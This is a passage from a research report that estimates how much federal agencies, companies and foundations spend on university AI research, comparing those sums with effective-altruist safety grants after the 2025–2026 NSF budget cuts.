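The share of an agency's budget that reaches universities varies. In fiscal 2024 NSF committed $6.9 billion to universities for science and engineering, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *In FY 2024, Federal Science and Engineering Support for Higher Education Declined* (2026). That was about 76% of NSF's $9.06 billion budget. The Department of Health and Human Services committed $27.9 billion, about 58% of a typical recent NIH budget. Much of NIH's remaining money goes to hospitals such as Massachusetts General, whose grants count as funding for non-profits even though their researchers often hold university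 posts.

The university share of Defense funding is the hardest to estimate. Defense committed $5.1 billion to universities, less than 4% of its spending on research, development and testing, because most of that spending goes to developing and testing military equipment. Universities receive a larger share of its computing research money. The $1.15 billion they reported receiving from Defense for computing equals about 32% of everything Defense reported to NITRD in 2024. The estimate below uses 4% as the low case and 32% as the high case.

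The same comparison gives about 5% for the Department of Energy, because its national laboratories do most of its computing research. For Energy and all the smaller agencies, the estimate uses 5% as the low case and 25%, a deliberately generous guess, as the high case.

| Funder | AI research, 2024 | Assumed share reaching universities | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $1,270 million | 58% | $737 million | $737 million |
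| NSF | $825 million | 76% | $627 million | $627 million |
| Defense | $806 million | 4% to 32% | $32 million | $258 million |
| Energy and all others | $1,011 million | 5% to 25% | $51 million | $253 million |
| **Total** | **$3,911 million** | **37% to 48%** | **$1,447 million** | **$1,875 million** |

So universities received roughly $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion of federal AI money. Estimating the total from all sources requires assuming that AI research has the same mix of funders as related fields. The federal government pays for 66% of university computing research and 55% of life sciences research. Dividing the NIH money by 0.55 and the other federal money by 0.66 gives a total of $2.4 billion to $3.1 billion for AI research in all parts of US universities.

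Several official figures suggest that AI is a little over a third of computing research. In 2024, it made up 35% of the spending that agencies reported to NITRD, and 41% of NSF's part. A narrower NSF count, in the *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter of its 2026 budget request, puts AI at $342 million of the computing directorate's 2024 budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) gives that budget as $989 million, so AI's share was again 35%.

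A low case of 35% is therefore reasonable. The high case is 50%, because by 2024 a lot of research on computer vision, language, robotics and security relied on machine learning even when its funder classified it as something else. These percentages of $3.96 billion give a range of $1.4 billion to $2.0 billion, of which $300 million to $430 million would be universities' own money.

| What the estimate covers | Starting point | Low | High |
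|---|---|---|---|
| AI within university computing research | HERD Survey | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| AI research in all university fields | NITRD figures | $2.4 billion | $3.1 billion |

The gap between the two rows comes mostly from medicine. NIH's AI funding for universities is about $737 million in this estimate, but universities reported only $214 million from the whole health department for all computing research. Most of NIH's AI money must therefore be classified as life sciences in the HERD Survey. Without NIH, the federal estimate based on NITRD falls to between $0.7 billion and $1.1 billion. Taking 35% to 50% of federal computing money in the HERD Survey gives $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion. The ranges overlap, which is some reassurance that the assumptions aren't wildly wrong, although some of the assumptions draw on the same data.

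The charge against effective-altruist funders mostly concerns what computer scientists study, so the estimate for AI within computing research is the more relevant one. Both estimates leave out professors' ordinary salaries and the free or discounted computing power that some companies provide, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

### What Congress approved for 2026

A cut in government funding would raise every other funder's share even if they gave no more. The Trump administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF for 2026, 57% less than the year before. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $7.0 billion, and the Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion.

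Congress settled on $8.75 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in fiscal year 2026, and the President signed it into law on January 23, according to FAS's *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026). The *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) from COSSA, a group that lobbies for social science, calls this a 3.4% cut, but its 2025 baseline includes $234 million for construction that the President had cancelled. The cut was less than 1% of the $8.826 billion that NSF planned to use in 2025, according to the agency's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

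NSF's main research account stayed at $7.18 billion, while Congress cut the separate budget for science education by about a fifth, to $938 million. COSSA also reports a 14% cut to the research account, but that seems to be a mistake, because its 2025 figure includes the education budget.

Congress tried to protect individual fields as well. It told NSF not to cut any research directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level, which would leave the computing directorate with at least about $940 million. It also provided $30 million for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. This amount is only about 35 times the yearly value of Open Philanthropy's computing grant to Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley.

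The other large funders of academic AI also kept their budgets. The University of Washington's *Final FY26 Appropriations Bills Released* (2026) lists $48.7 billion for NIH, up $415 million, and $145.9 billion for Defense research and development, up $4.7 billion. These agency-wide budgets don't show how AI funding changed, but they make a one-third fall in federal AI research look unlikely.

### Grants cancelled and held up

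NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had provided for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). The Trump administration had also cancelled or suspended nearly 1,400 NSF grants by April 2026, according to QOSHE's *National Science Foundation’s future in limbo as Trump eyes cuts* (2026), a copy of an article from The Hill.

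NSF made about 8,650 new awards in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985 (Agarwal 2026, *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*). The pace fell again in 2026. By early July, the computing directorate had made 474 grants, 43% fewer than its average of 838 by the same point in 2021 to 2024. Grants across NSF as a whole fell more, by 63%.

NSF's funding commitments fell by much less than its number of new grants. In mid-September, Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, put NSF's commitments for the year at $6.3 billion, down 22% from $8.1 billion a year earlier. Part of the reason is that NSF used to spread many grants over several annual budgets, but now pays for most new grants in full at the start while also paying off the balance on older ones. A five-year, $1 million grant that would once have taken $200,000 from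 the first year's budget now takes all of it from that budget, which leaves less for other applicants. 文 (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese summary of Nature's reporting, describes this change and says that NSF expected to finish the year with about 6,100 new grants, 46% below the 2021–2024 average.

Some of the withheld money may still reach AI researchers. NSF does not have to return it to the Treasury this year, and the Nature report says that an NSF employee expected most of $1 billion held in a central account to go to a programme on subjects such as AI and advanced materials. But universities may not get all of it. According to Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets*, unnamed sources suspect that NSF cut existing programmes to fund X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative for independent research teams. If so, NSF and Coefficient Giving are both moving money towards independent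 organisations.

NIH, by contrast, committed its full budget in both 2025 and 2026 (AAMC, *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding*, 2026), but it made fewer awards each year, many of them late.

### How much the cuts change other funders' shares

If NSF's AI spending fell by the same 22% as its total commitments, the loss would be about $200 million, or about 5% of all federal AI research in the NITRD estimate for 2025. A 22% cut to NSF's $910 million in the HERD Survey would also remove about 5% of university computing research funding. In either case, a private funder that had supplied 1% of the total would then supply about 1.05%.

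The administration's original proposal would have had a much larger effect, cutting federal AI research funding by a third from its 2025 level. If that cut had applied equally to universities and nobody had replaced the money, the total would have fallen by about 22%, and the same private funder's share would have risen from 1% to almost 1.3%, which is still small.

Cuts to new grants reduce total spending slowly, because professors can keep spending their existing grants for years. Measured by the number of new awards, a funder that made as many computing grants in 2026 as before would have grown by about 77% relative to NSF's computing directorate. A new professor looking for a first grant that year had far fewer NSF awards to compete for, and universities were less able to help. Agarwal reports that many leading research universities were running out of the "bridge funding" they use to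 carry laboratories between grants. The cuts may therefore have given private donors more influence over young researchers than their share of total spending suggests.

The cuts began in 2025, after Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety at universities for nearly a decade, so they can't have helped its earlier grants redirect researchers.

### AI's protected place in the requests

The administration presented AI as an exception to its cuts. WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation* quotes the 2026 request as keeping AI research "at current levels". This is true by NSF's own narrower count, in which AI funding would have risen from $636 million in 2024 to $655 million in 2026. In the federal NITRD figures, which cover different activities, NSF's AI research funding would have fallen by 37% over the same period.

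Even by NSF's count, the request would have shifted AI money from computing to biology and geosciences. The computing directorate's AI spending would have dropped from $342 million to $285 million, while AI spending would have risen from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in geosciences. Because the request cut the rest of computing much more deeply, AI's share of the computing directorate's budget would have risen from 35% to 82%. Computer scientists who worked on databases or programming languages would have had a strong reason to connect their research to AI.

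That is redirection by a funder on a larger scale than anything in Open Philanthropy's university grants. Computing would have lost $58 million in AI funding, more than twice the high estimate of $26 million for all those grants in 2025. Congress rejected the overall request, so this shift may not have happened, but it shows how much money one ordinary budget decision can move.

The administration has tried again for 2027, requesting $3.96 billion for NSF, including $346 million for the computing directorate and the same $655 million for AI. The American Institute of Physics reports that NSF would make only 2,900 competitive awards under this request, compared with 7,400 in 2025. Separately, the White House has pledged $5 billion from several agencies to promote AI in science, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*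 (2026). The pledge covers datasets and research facilities as well as research awards, so not all of it counts as academic AI funding.

### Public funders outside the United States

These totals exclude what other governments spend at their own universities. In the UK, the main public funder of academic AI is UK Research and Innovation, chiefly through its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Universities in the EU can apply to Horizon Europe, a seven-year programme worth about €95 billion across all fields, and to national bodies such as the German Research Foundation. Canada supports AI through its Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council and through the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which began in 2017 with C$125 million and built up research institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Open Philanthropy's grants to Oxford and Toronto should be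 compared with this funding rather than with the US total.

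## Company money for academic AI research

Companies paid for $188 million of university computing research in fiscal 2024, about 5% of the total, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. They contribute more than this, because much of what they give academics isn't recorded as business research grants. Even the recorded money appears to exceed what effective-altruist funders give universities, though companies have so far given less than those funders in grants specifically for AI safety.

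The $188 million comes from the HERD Survey and covers all for-profit sponsors, including defence contractors and carmakers as well as technology companies. If 35% to 50% of it went to AI, the same range as for computing research in general, companies funded $66 million to $94 million of AI research. The true figure may be higher, since companies probably favour AI more than the government does.

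By this measure, companies are no more important to university research in computing than in other subjects. They pay for 5.4% of university research across all fields and 8% in health sciences. Computing's share seems low for a field that some of the world's richest companies depend on. This is partly because technology companies do most of their research themselves and partly because of the survey's rules.

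### What the business figure leaves out

Universities report some company money under other headings. The National Science Foundation's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey FY 2023*, a questionnaire for universities, has separate rules for contracts, gifts and money from company foundations. The 2024 form, posted by Oklahoma State University, keeps the rule on gifts. Other kinds of support never pass through a university's research accounts, so the survey doesn't count them.

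| What a company provides | Where it appears in the HERD Survey |
|---|---|
| Research grant or contract | Business |
| Grant from the company's charitable foundation | Non-profit organisations |
| Gift that must go to research | All other sources |
| Gift with no restrictions | The university's own funds, if it spends the gift on research |
| Student fellowship | Depends on whether it passes through the university and pays for research |
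| New building | Nowhere |
| Free computing credits, data or access to models | Generally nowhere |
| Second job for a professor, or internship for a student | Generally nowhere |

Company money recorded under other headings can't be enormous. Non-profits funded $110 million of computing research and "all other sources" funded $108 million. If all of it had come from companies, the company share would have been about 10% instead of 5%. It was certainly less, because those categories also include independent foundations, foreign governments and other universities. Unrestricted gifts could add something, but nobody outside the universities can separate them from the universities' other funds.

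It is harder to estimate an upper limit for in-kind support. Open Philanthropy's computing grant to Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley should appear in the survey as the lab spends it. If a cloud company had given the lab the same amount of computing as free credits, the survey would probably not have counted them.

AI academics began to earn a growing share of their income from second jobs around 2017, according to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of a 2026 study of the same name by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues. The study linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Some of those second jobs may not be at technology companies. A salary that a company pays directly to a professor is not university research spending, even if it affects the professor's choice of problems.

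Readers of a professor's papers may not know about these jobs either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a policy paper that did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai.

### How many professors have taken company money

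The best-known count of professors funded by big technology companies is in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla. It covers the 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley. The Abdallas searched the professors' websites and published CVs for awards or grants from fourteen companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia, Huawei and OpenAI. They counted a professor whose CV mentioned no such award or grant as a "no", and a professor who published too little information to judge as "unknown".

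Professors with unknown funding were the largest group, at 118 of the 267, and the headline percentages exclude them. The last column of the table below shows the lowest and highest possible results, depending on whether none or all of these professors had received company money.

| Faculty | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, of those known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
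| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The most quoted result is that 58% of AI ethics faculty, or 19 of 33 professors, had received funding from the companies. This group consists of computer scientists at these four universities who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. It would include someone with one fairness paper and fifty on computer vision, but not a philosopher or lawyer who worked only on AI ethics. Professors counted as funded if they had ever received a grant or award from one of the companies, possibly many years earlier and possibly for unrelated work. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of their research the companies paid for.

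It also doesn't show that companies targeted ethics, since the share was the same 58% for AI faculty in general.

The Abdallas also used a broader measure that added company funding during a professor's graduate studies and any past employment, including internships and consulting. On that measure, 84% of all the computer scientists with known histories had a financial tie, as did 32 of the 33 in AI ethics. These percentages are probably too high, because a single internship on a CV is enough to establish a tie, while ruling one out requires a complete record of the professor's career. Counting every professor with an unknown history as having no tie lowers the figures to 47% for all the computer scientists and 65% for those in AI ethics.

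The data are from 2020, before ChatGPT and most of the growth in AI safety philanthropy. They come from four elite departments, and the Abdallas warn against generalising to all academics. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis since.

### Newer counts, from papers

More recent studies count papers instead of professors. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 and sorted them by the funders named in their acknowledgements. Companies had funded 10% of the papers, public bodies or non-profits had funded 51%, and about 40% acknowledged no funding. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

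This is about the closest available proxy for a funding share, and like the HERD Survey, it puts companies well behind governments and non-profits. But it is a lower bound, because authors sometimes forget to list a funder and may not count free computing power or data as funding. The study also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the most important machine learning conferences, because its database did not cover it.

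It is hard to know how much acknowledgements leave out, but there is a worrying estimate from a neighbouring field. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They could identify ties in only 20% from the papers themselves, but found recent ties in 49% after searching other public records. Among papers with no declared competing interests, 42% had recent ties.

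Even that search missed a lot. The researchers could compare public funding records with CVs for the academics who had edited these papers, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. This doesn't justify multiplying the AI conferences' 10% by seven, because the sample of editors was small, social media researchers depend unusually heavily on a few platforms for data, and much of the missing funding went to people whose other ties were already visible. But the true share for AI could easily be well above 10%.

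Counting authors' employers gives a higher figure for company involvement than counting funders. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) looked at 58,687 papers on natural language processing (AI that deals with human language) and found that 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The yearly share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024.

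About nine in ten of these papers also had at least one author with no company affiliation, which suggests that companies mostly contribute to this literature through collaboration. A professor who writes a paper with a Google researcher may receive no money from Google, but the company still influences which question they work on.

### Industry's lead over universities

Companies also affect academic research through what they do outside universities. According to MIT Sloan's summary of an influential 2023 comparison by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, roughly 70% of people with AI doctorates now take jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Company models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, a rough sign of the gap in computing power. Companies built 96% of the largest models and led on 91% of the benchmarks the researchers tracked.

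Companies still produce far more notable AI models than universities do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies produced 87, universities produced one, and the two jointly produced five. Epoch AI, which compiled the list, chooses models partly for advancing the state of the art, and this favours expensive systems. Universities do plenty of AI research that doesn't produce such models.

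Higher pay explains some of the movement of AI researchers from universities to industry. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. By 2019, 68% of the AI researchers they followed worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Those who left universities permanently then published 65% fewer papers a year. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to leave.

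These departures also affect the students who stay. A doctoral student who hopes to work at a company has a reason to choose a topic that companies hire for, whoever pays for the doctorate. No safety funder can offer nearly as many jobs, although the non-profits these funders support hire some graduates.

Industry's spending on its own research still shouldn't go into a count of academic funding. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) compare the $1.5 billion they say the federal government spent on non-defence academic AI research in 2021 with a similar sum that Google spent on DeepMind alone. The federal figure, however, covers AI spending by non-defence agencies in general, including work in their own laboratories, and DeepMind's budget mostly pays DeepMind's staff. The comparison shows how rich the companies are,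 but not how much influence they bought at universities.

Drawing on earlier research, Chesterman and Loy report that companies' own AI safety work concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, and gives less support to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Gebru and other critics blame effective-altruist money for shifting research in much the same direction. If companies and effective altruists both favour alignment, a rise in academic alignment papers can't by itself show which of them caused it.

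### Company grants for safety research

Technology companies have also set up grant programmes open to academics for safety research, though these are small by the industry's standards.

In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million of "Superalignment Fast Grants" for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, provided some of the money. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

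The AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023, is about the same size. Its founding company donors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the original members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund had over $10 million in total, of which more than $5 million went to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals.

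Four of the 11 recipients were universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. Their projects included detecting biological threats and testing the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. If all 11 grants were equal, the four universities would have received a little under $2 million in total. The other recipients were companies and independent organisations, including FAR.AI, which Open Philanthropy has also funded.

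Some of the fund's money came from philanthropy rather than companies. Jaan Tallinn of the Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed, as did Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The announcement doesn't list how much each gave. The fund therefore belongs partly on the wide list of effective-altruist money and partly under industry, and assigning all of it to either one would make the comparison slightly inaccurate.

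Companies have funded AI ethics in a similar way. *The Grey Hoodie Project* notes that Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the National Science Foundation. That programme was as large as OpenAI's fast grants and the AI Safety Fund combined.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could soon outgrow all of these. It plans to give away about $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, perhaps $250 million of it through an "AI resilience" programme run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models, and the Foundation has not said how much universities will get. By mid-2026 the Foundation had announced only about $130 million of grants for all causes. Its grants to US universities will probably appear in the HERD Survey as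 non-profit money, although its wealth depends on the value of OpenAI.

### Companies compared with safety funders

Companies provide more money than Open Philanthropy for academic AI research as a whole. They gave an estimated $66 million to $94 million in fiscal 2024, which is 2.5 to 16 times the $6 million to $26 million that Open Philanthropy's university grants were worth in 2025. The comparison favors Open Philanthropy because its range includes policy research and grants to universities abroad, while the company figure covers only computing research in the United States and excludes in-kind support.

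Companies have also funded many more professors. The Open Philanthropy university grants identified so far, going back to 2016, are led by roughly 40 academics in several countries. The Abdallas found 77 professors with company funding in just four departments, and one company had funded 44 of them. The list of Open Philanthropy grants is incomplete, but it would have to be missing a great many for Open Philanthropy to have funded as many professors as companies have across all computer science departments.

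But the number of professors is a crude measure of influence, because the Abdallas counted a small award from ten years earlier the same as a grant that paid for half a laboratory. Open Philanthropy's alignment grants in April 2022 averaged about $600,000 a recipient, enough to support several students for years on a topic the funder chose. A professor who receives that much for one project has probably changed research direction more than a colleague who once won a company research prize.

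Company money may be concentrated too. In the social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent company ties for 21% of authors, but those authors had worked on about half of the papers. Authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had ties. If AI is similar, companies have most influence over prominent professors, who also review papers and train students. Counting the researchers with ties would then understate the companies' influence.

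But effective altruists have offered more than companies in grants made specifically for safety. OpenAI's fast grants and the AI Safety Fund have totaled about $20 million since late 2023, including the philanthropists' contributions and money that went to non-academics. Open Philanthropy planned to spend twice that in its 2025 call for proposals alone, which was also open to non-academics. So companies have more influence on what AI academics in general work on, but effective altruists have had more grant money available for professors who want to study catastrophic risk.

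The OpenAI Foundation may change this. It may spend $250 million on AI resilience, and if a tenth of that went to university research on model safety, the $25 million would be about the same as the high estimate for all of Open Philanthropy's university grants in 2025.

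## AI grants from other foundations

Non-profit organisations together funded $110 million of university computing research in fiscal 2024, under 3% of the total, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, so one large donor can matter a great deal. The clearest example outside effective altruism is Schmidt Sciences, whose AI grants are worth roughly as much a year as Open Philanthropy's grants to universities. The foundations that fund AI ethics have pledged far more, but very little of what they have announced so far has gone to universities.

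### A small pool

The $110 million comes from the HERD Survey and should include the American part of the effective-altruist grants. If 35% to 50% of it paid for AI research, as assumed for computing research in general, non-profits supplied $38 million to $55 million. A foundation that spent $10 million a year on AI in computer science departments would then provide about a fifth to a quarter of the non-profit money for the subject, but well under 1% of the total funding for AI research in those departments, because the government and the universities provide much more.

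Non-profits paid for a larger share of university research in the subjects where people study AI's effects on society, at 15% in the social sciences, 16% in law and 20% in political science. A donor who funds AI governance research therefore competes with less government money than one who funds machine learning research.

### Schmidt Sciences

Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences, which supports research in several sciences. Its largest regular AI programme for academics is AI2050, which launched in 2022 and awards fellowships for work that could make AI benefit humanity by 2050. Early-career fellows chosen in 2023 could each receive up to $300,000 over two years, from a total of $5.5 million. The next, larger group of 25 fellows could share up to $12 million over two years (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). In November 2025, Schmidt Sciences offered more than $18 million over three years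 to another 28 fellows, bringing the total to 99 fellows (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Funding for each of the last two groups comes to about $6 million a year.

Nearly all of this money goes to academics. Of the 28 fellows chosen in 2025, 27 held or were about to take up academic posts, 16 of them at American universities. The exception was Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that Open Philanthropy also funds. The 2026 group also has 28 fellows, but more of them may work outside universities. Six of the 2026 fellows belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and at least four of those six are at research institutes such as Inria in France.

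Most AI2050 projects are not about catastrophic risk. The senior fellows of 2025 include a chemist at Toronto who wants to build an AI chemist and an Oxford professor who wants AI to reason about history. Dawn Song's work at Berkeley, on tools that write code and prove that it is secure, is closer to safety. The programme does steer research by requiring applicants to address a list of "hard problems", but towards many subjects.

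Schmidt Sciences also has a programme specifically for safety. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects to find better ways of testing large language models, so that the models cause less harm, make fewer errors and are harder to misuse. The projects average about $370,000 each, compared with about $600,000 per recipient in Open Philanthropy's April 2022 alignment round. The announcement doesn't give the universities' share of the money, but the three researchers it names are all academics: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton.

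This programme is partly tied to effective-altruist money. Open Philanthropy has also funded Narayanan, and the Center for AI Safety, which gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, supplied computing power for the 27 projects. OpenAI supplied access to its models. The programme's director, Michael Belinsky, said that philanthropy, companies and governments all underfund the field. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the figures for company grants and non-profit money in computing fit his claim.

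If the safety grants run for two or three years, they add $3 million to $5 million a year to the $12 million from the two latest AI2050 groups with published totals. That makes roughly $15 million to $17 million in 2026, well within the $6 million to $26 million range for Open Philanthropy's university grants in 2025. The total is probably higher, because Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report* mentions a further programme on trustworthy AI and says that it doesn't list everything the organisation supports.

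Schmidt Sciences also backs the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads. UK AISI puts the project's funds at £27 million and has announced the first 60 grants. Only part of the money comes from foundations, because the other backers include governments, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Safety is not Schmidt Sciences' main interest in AI, though. In December 2025 it awarded $11 million to teams using AI in archaeology, history and literature (Schmidt Sciences, 2025), slightly more than its first round of safety grants. In October 2026 it announced another $10 million for AI and the humanities.

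### Humanity AI

The largest pledge for AI ethics and public-interest work comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard and the Omidyar Network. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. Part of the $500 million will go through a shared fund, and the members will give the rest directly in "aligned" grants. Since each member presumably decides which of its grants are aligned, some of the money may go to work it would have supported anyway.

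An average of $100 million a year would nearly equal what non-profits now spend on university computing research, but universities have received little of it so far. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first $8 million from the shared fund. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project led by the research institute Data & Society to bring people together in libraries to discuss AI. The grantees include Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, but no universities.

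The other $10 million in that announcement was for an open call, which is unlikely to help universities much. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* asks for projects led by workers, artists, students and other affected groups, and rules out projects that are mainly research. Academics could still take part in some of the eligible work, such as auditing AI systems or building datasets.

MacArthur's own aligned grants are slightly more academic. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight recipients, whose grants total $10 million. The London School of Economics, the only university among them, received $2 million for a global forum on AI and social science. The rest went to think tanks, independent institutes and a journalism organisation.

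Universities therefore received $2 million of the $18 million that these two lists cover, or 11%. If that share held for the whole pledge, universities would get about $11 million a year. This estimate is weak because the $18 million is less than 4% of the pledge and excludes the other nine members' own grants. Those members include the Mellon Foundation, a major funder of the humanities at universities.

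Older science foundations are harder to compare because many don't report AI separately. The Sloan Foundation's *Grants Database*, for example, records about 200 grants a year, worth roughly $80 million, across science, engineering, mathematics and economics. Sloan would have to spend a fifth of that on AI to match the estimate for Schmidt Sciences.

| Programme | Sum | Period | Purpose | Part for universities |
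|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, AI2050 | Over $18 million | 3 years from late 2025 | Making AI beneficial | Nearly all |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Science | $10 million | First round, 2025 | Testing language models | No total, but all three named recipients are academics |
| Humanity AI, shared fund | $8 million | First grants, 2026 | Public-interest work | None |
| MacArthur, aligned grants | $10 million | First grants | Public-interest work | $2 million |
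| Sloan, all subjects | About $80 million | Each year | Science and economics | No separate AI figure |

### University institutes founded by donors

Some of the largest private gifts for academic AI come from individuals. Besides Stephen Schwarzman's $350 million for MIT's college of computing, The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists $40 million from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen for a computing school at the University of Washington and $34 million from Dwight Diercks, an Nvidia executive, for the Milwaukee School of Engineering.

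These sums are not directly comparable with research grants. MIT's college covers all of computing, and MIT planned it around a new building and 50 new faculty posts. The gift is also meant to last. If MIT had put the whole $350 million into its endowment and spent 5% a year, the college would have received $17.5 million a year for all purposes. The yearly difference between this gift and Open Philanthropy's university grants is therefore much smaller than the difference between the totals.

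Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) spent $34.5 million in its 2025 financial year, a little over a third of it on research, according to its published accounts.

| HAI spending, 2025 financial year | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $12.6 million | 36.5% |
| Operations | $10.5 million | 30.5% |
| Community and programmes | $7.9 million | 23% |
| Faculty fellows and research scholars | $3.5 million | 10% |
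| **Total** | **$34.5 million** | **100%** |

The accounts list no separate spending on buildings. Counting the fellows and scholars, whose posts are partly for research, would raise the research share to about 47%. If MIT's college divided its money as HAI does, only $6 million to $8 million of the $17.5 million a year from a fully endowed Schwarzman gift would go to research.

HAI depends heavily on private money. Of its $36.2 million income, $30.3 million came from gifts and other private sources, $4.6 million from its endowment and $1.4 million from sponsored research. But not all of the private money was philanthropy. HAI secured $22 million through its industry programmes that year. If the $30.3 million includes most of that, companies supplied more of its income than individual donors did.

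Stanford HAI's research spending alone is about twice the low estimate of $6 million for Open Philanthropy's university grants in 2025, although all of it is at one university. *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* (2025) reports that HAI has granted $50 million to more than 400 academics since 2018, an average of about $125,000 each. The main exception to these small grants is a programme funded by the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee, which offers a team up to $2.5 million over three years.

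One of those teams, led by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, studied how to build societal values into the software that ranks social media posts. The team tested its method on more than 1,000 people, and Bernstein credits the grant with launching the work. This account comes from the institute's own publicity, which is not neutral evidence, but it suggests that a donor with no interest in AI catastrophe can start a line of research in much the same way that effective altruists hope to.

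### Ethics money and safety money

In the mid-2010s, donors interested in AI ethics gave on a similar scale to those interested in catastrophic risk. By 2017 the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, based at MIT and Harvard, had raised $26 million from Hoffman, the Omidyar Network and the Knight and Hewlett foundations. Open Philanthropy gave $43 million for technical safety that year, or about $13 million excluding its grant to OpenAI.

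Effective-altruist funders and other foundations were probably still committing fairly similar amounts to AI work in 2023. That November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations, several of which later joined Humanity AI, had committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest. Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024. The ten foundations didn't break their total down by year, so their yearly giving may have been well below Open Philanthropy's.

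| Year | Ethics and public interest | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $26 million raised to date by the MIT and Harvard initiative | $43 million, of which $30 million was for OpenAI |
| 2023–24 | Over $200 million pledged, with no yearly figure | $168 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024 |
| 2026 | About $100 million, if Humanity AI spends its pledge evenly | $1.2 billion expected from the narrow list |

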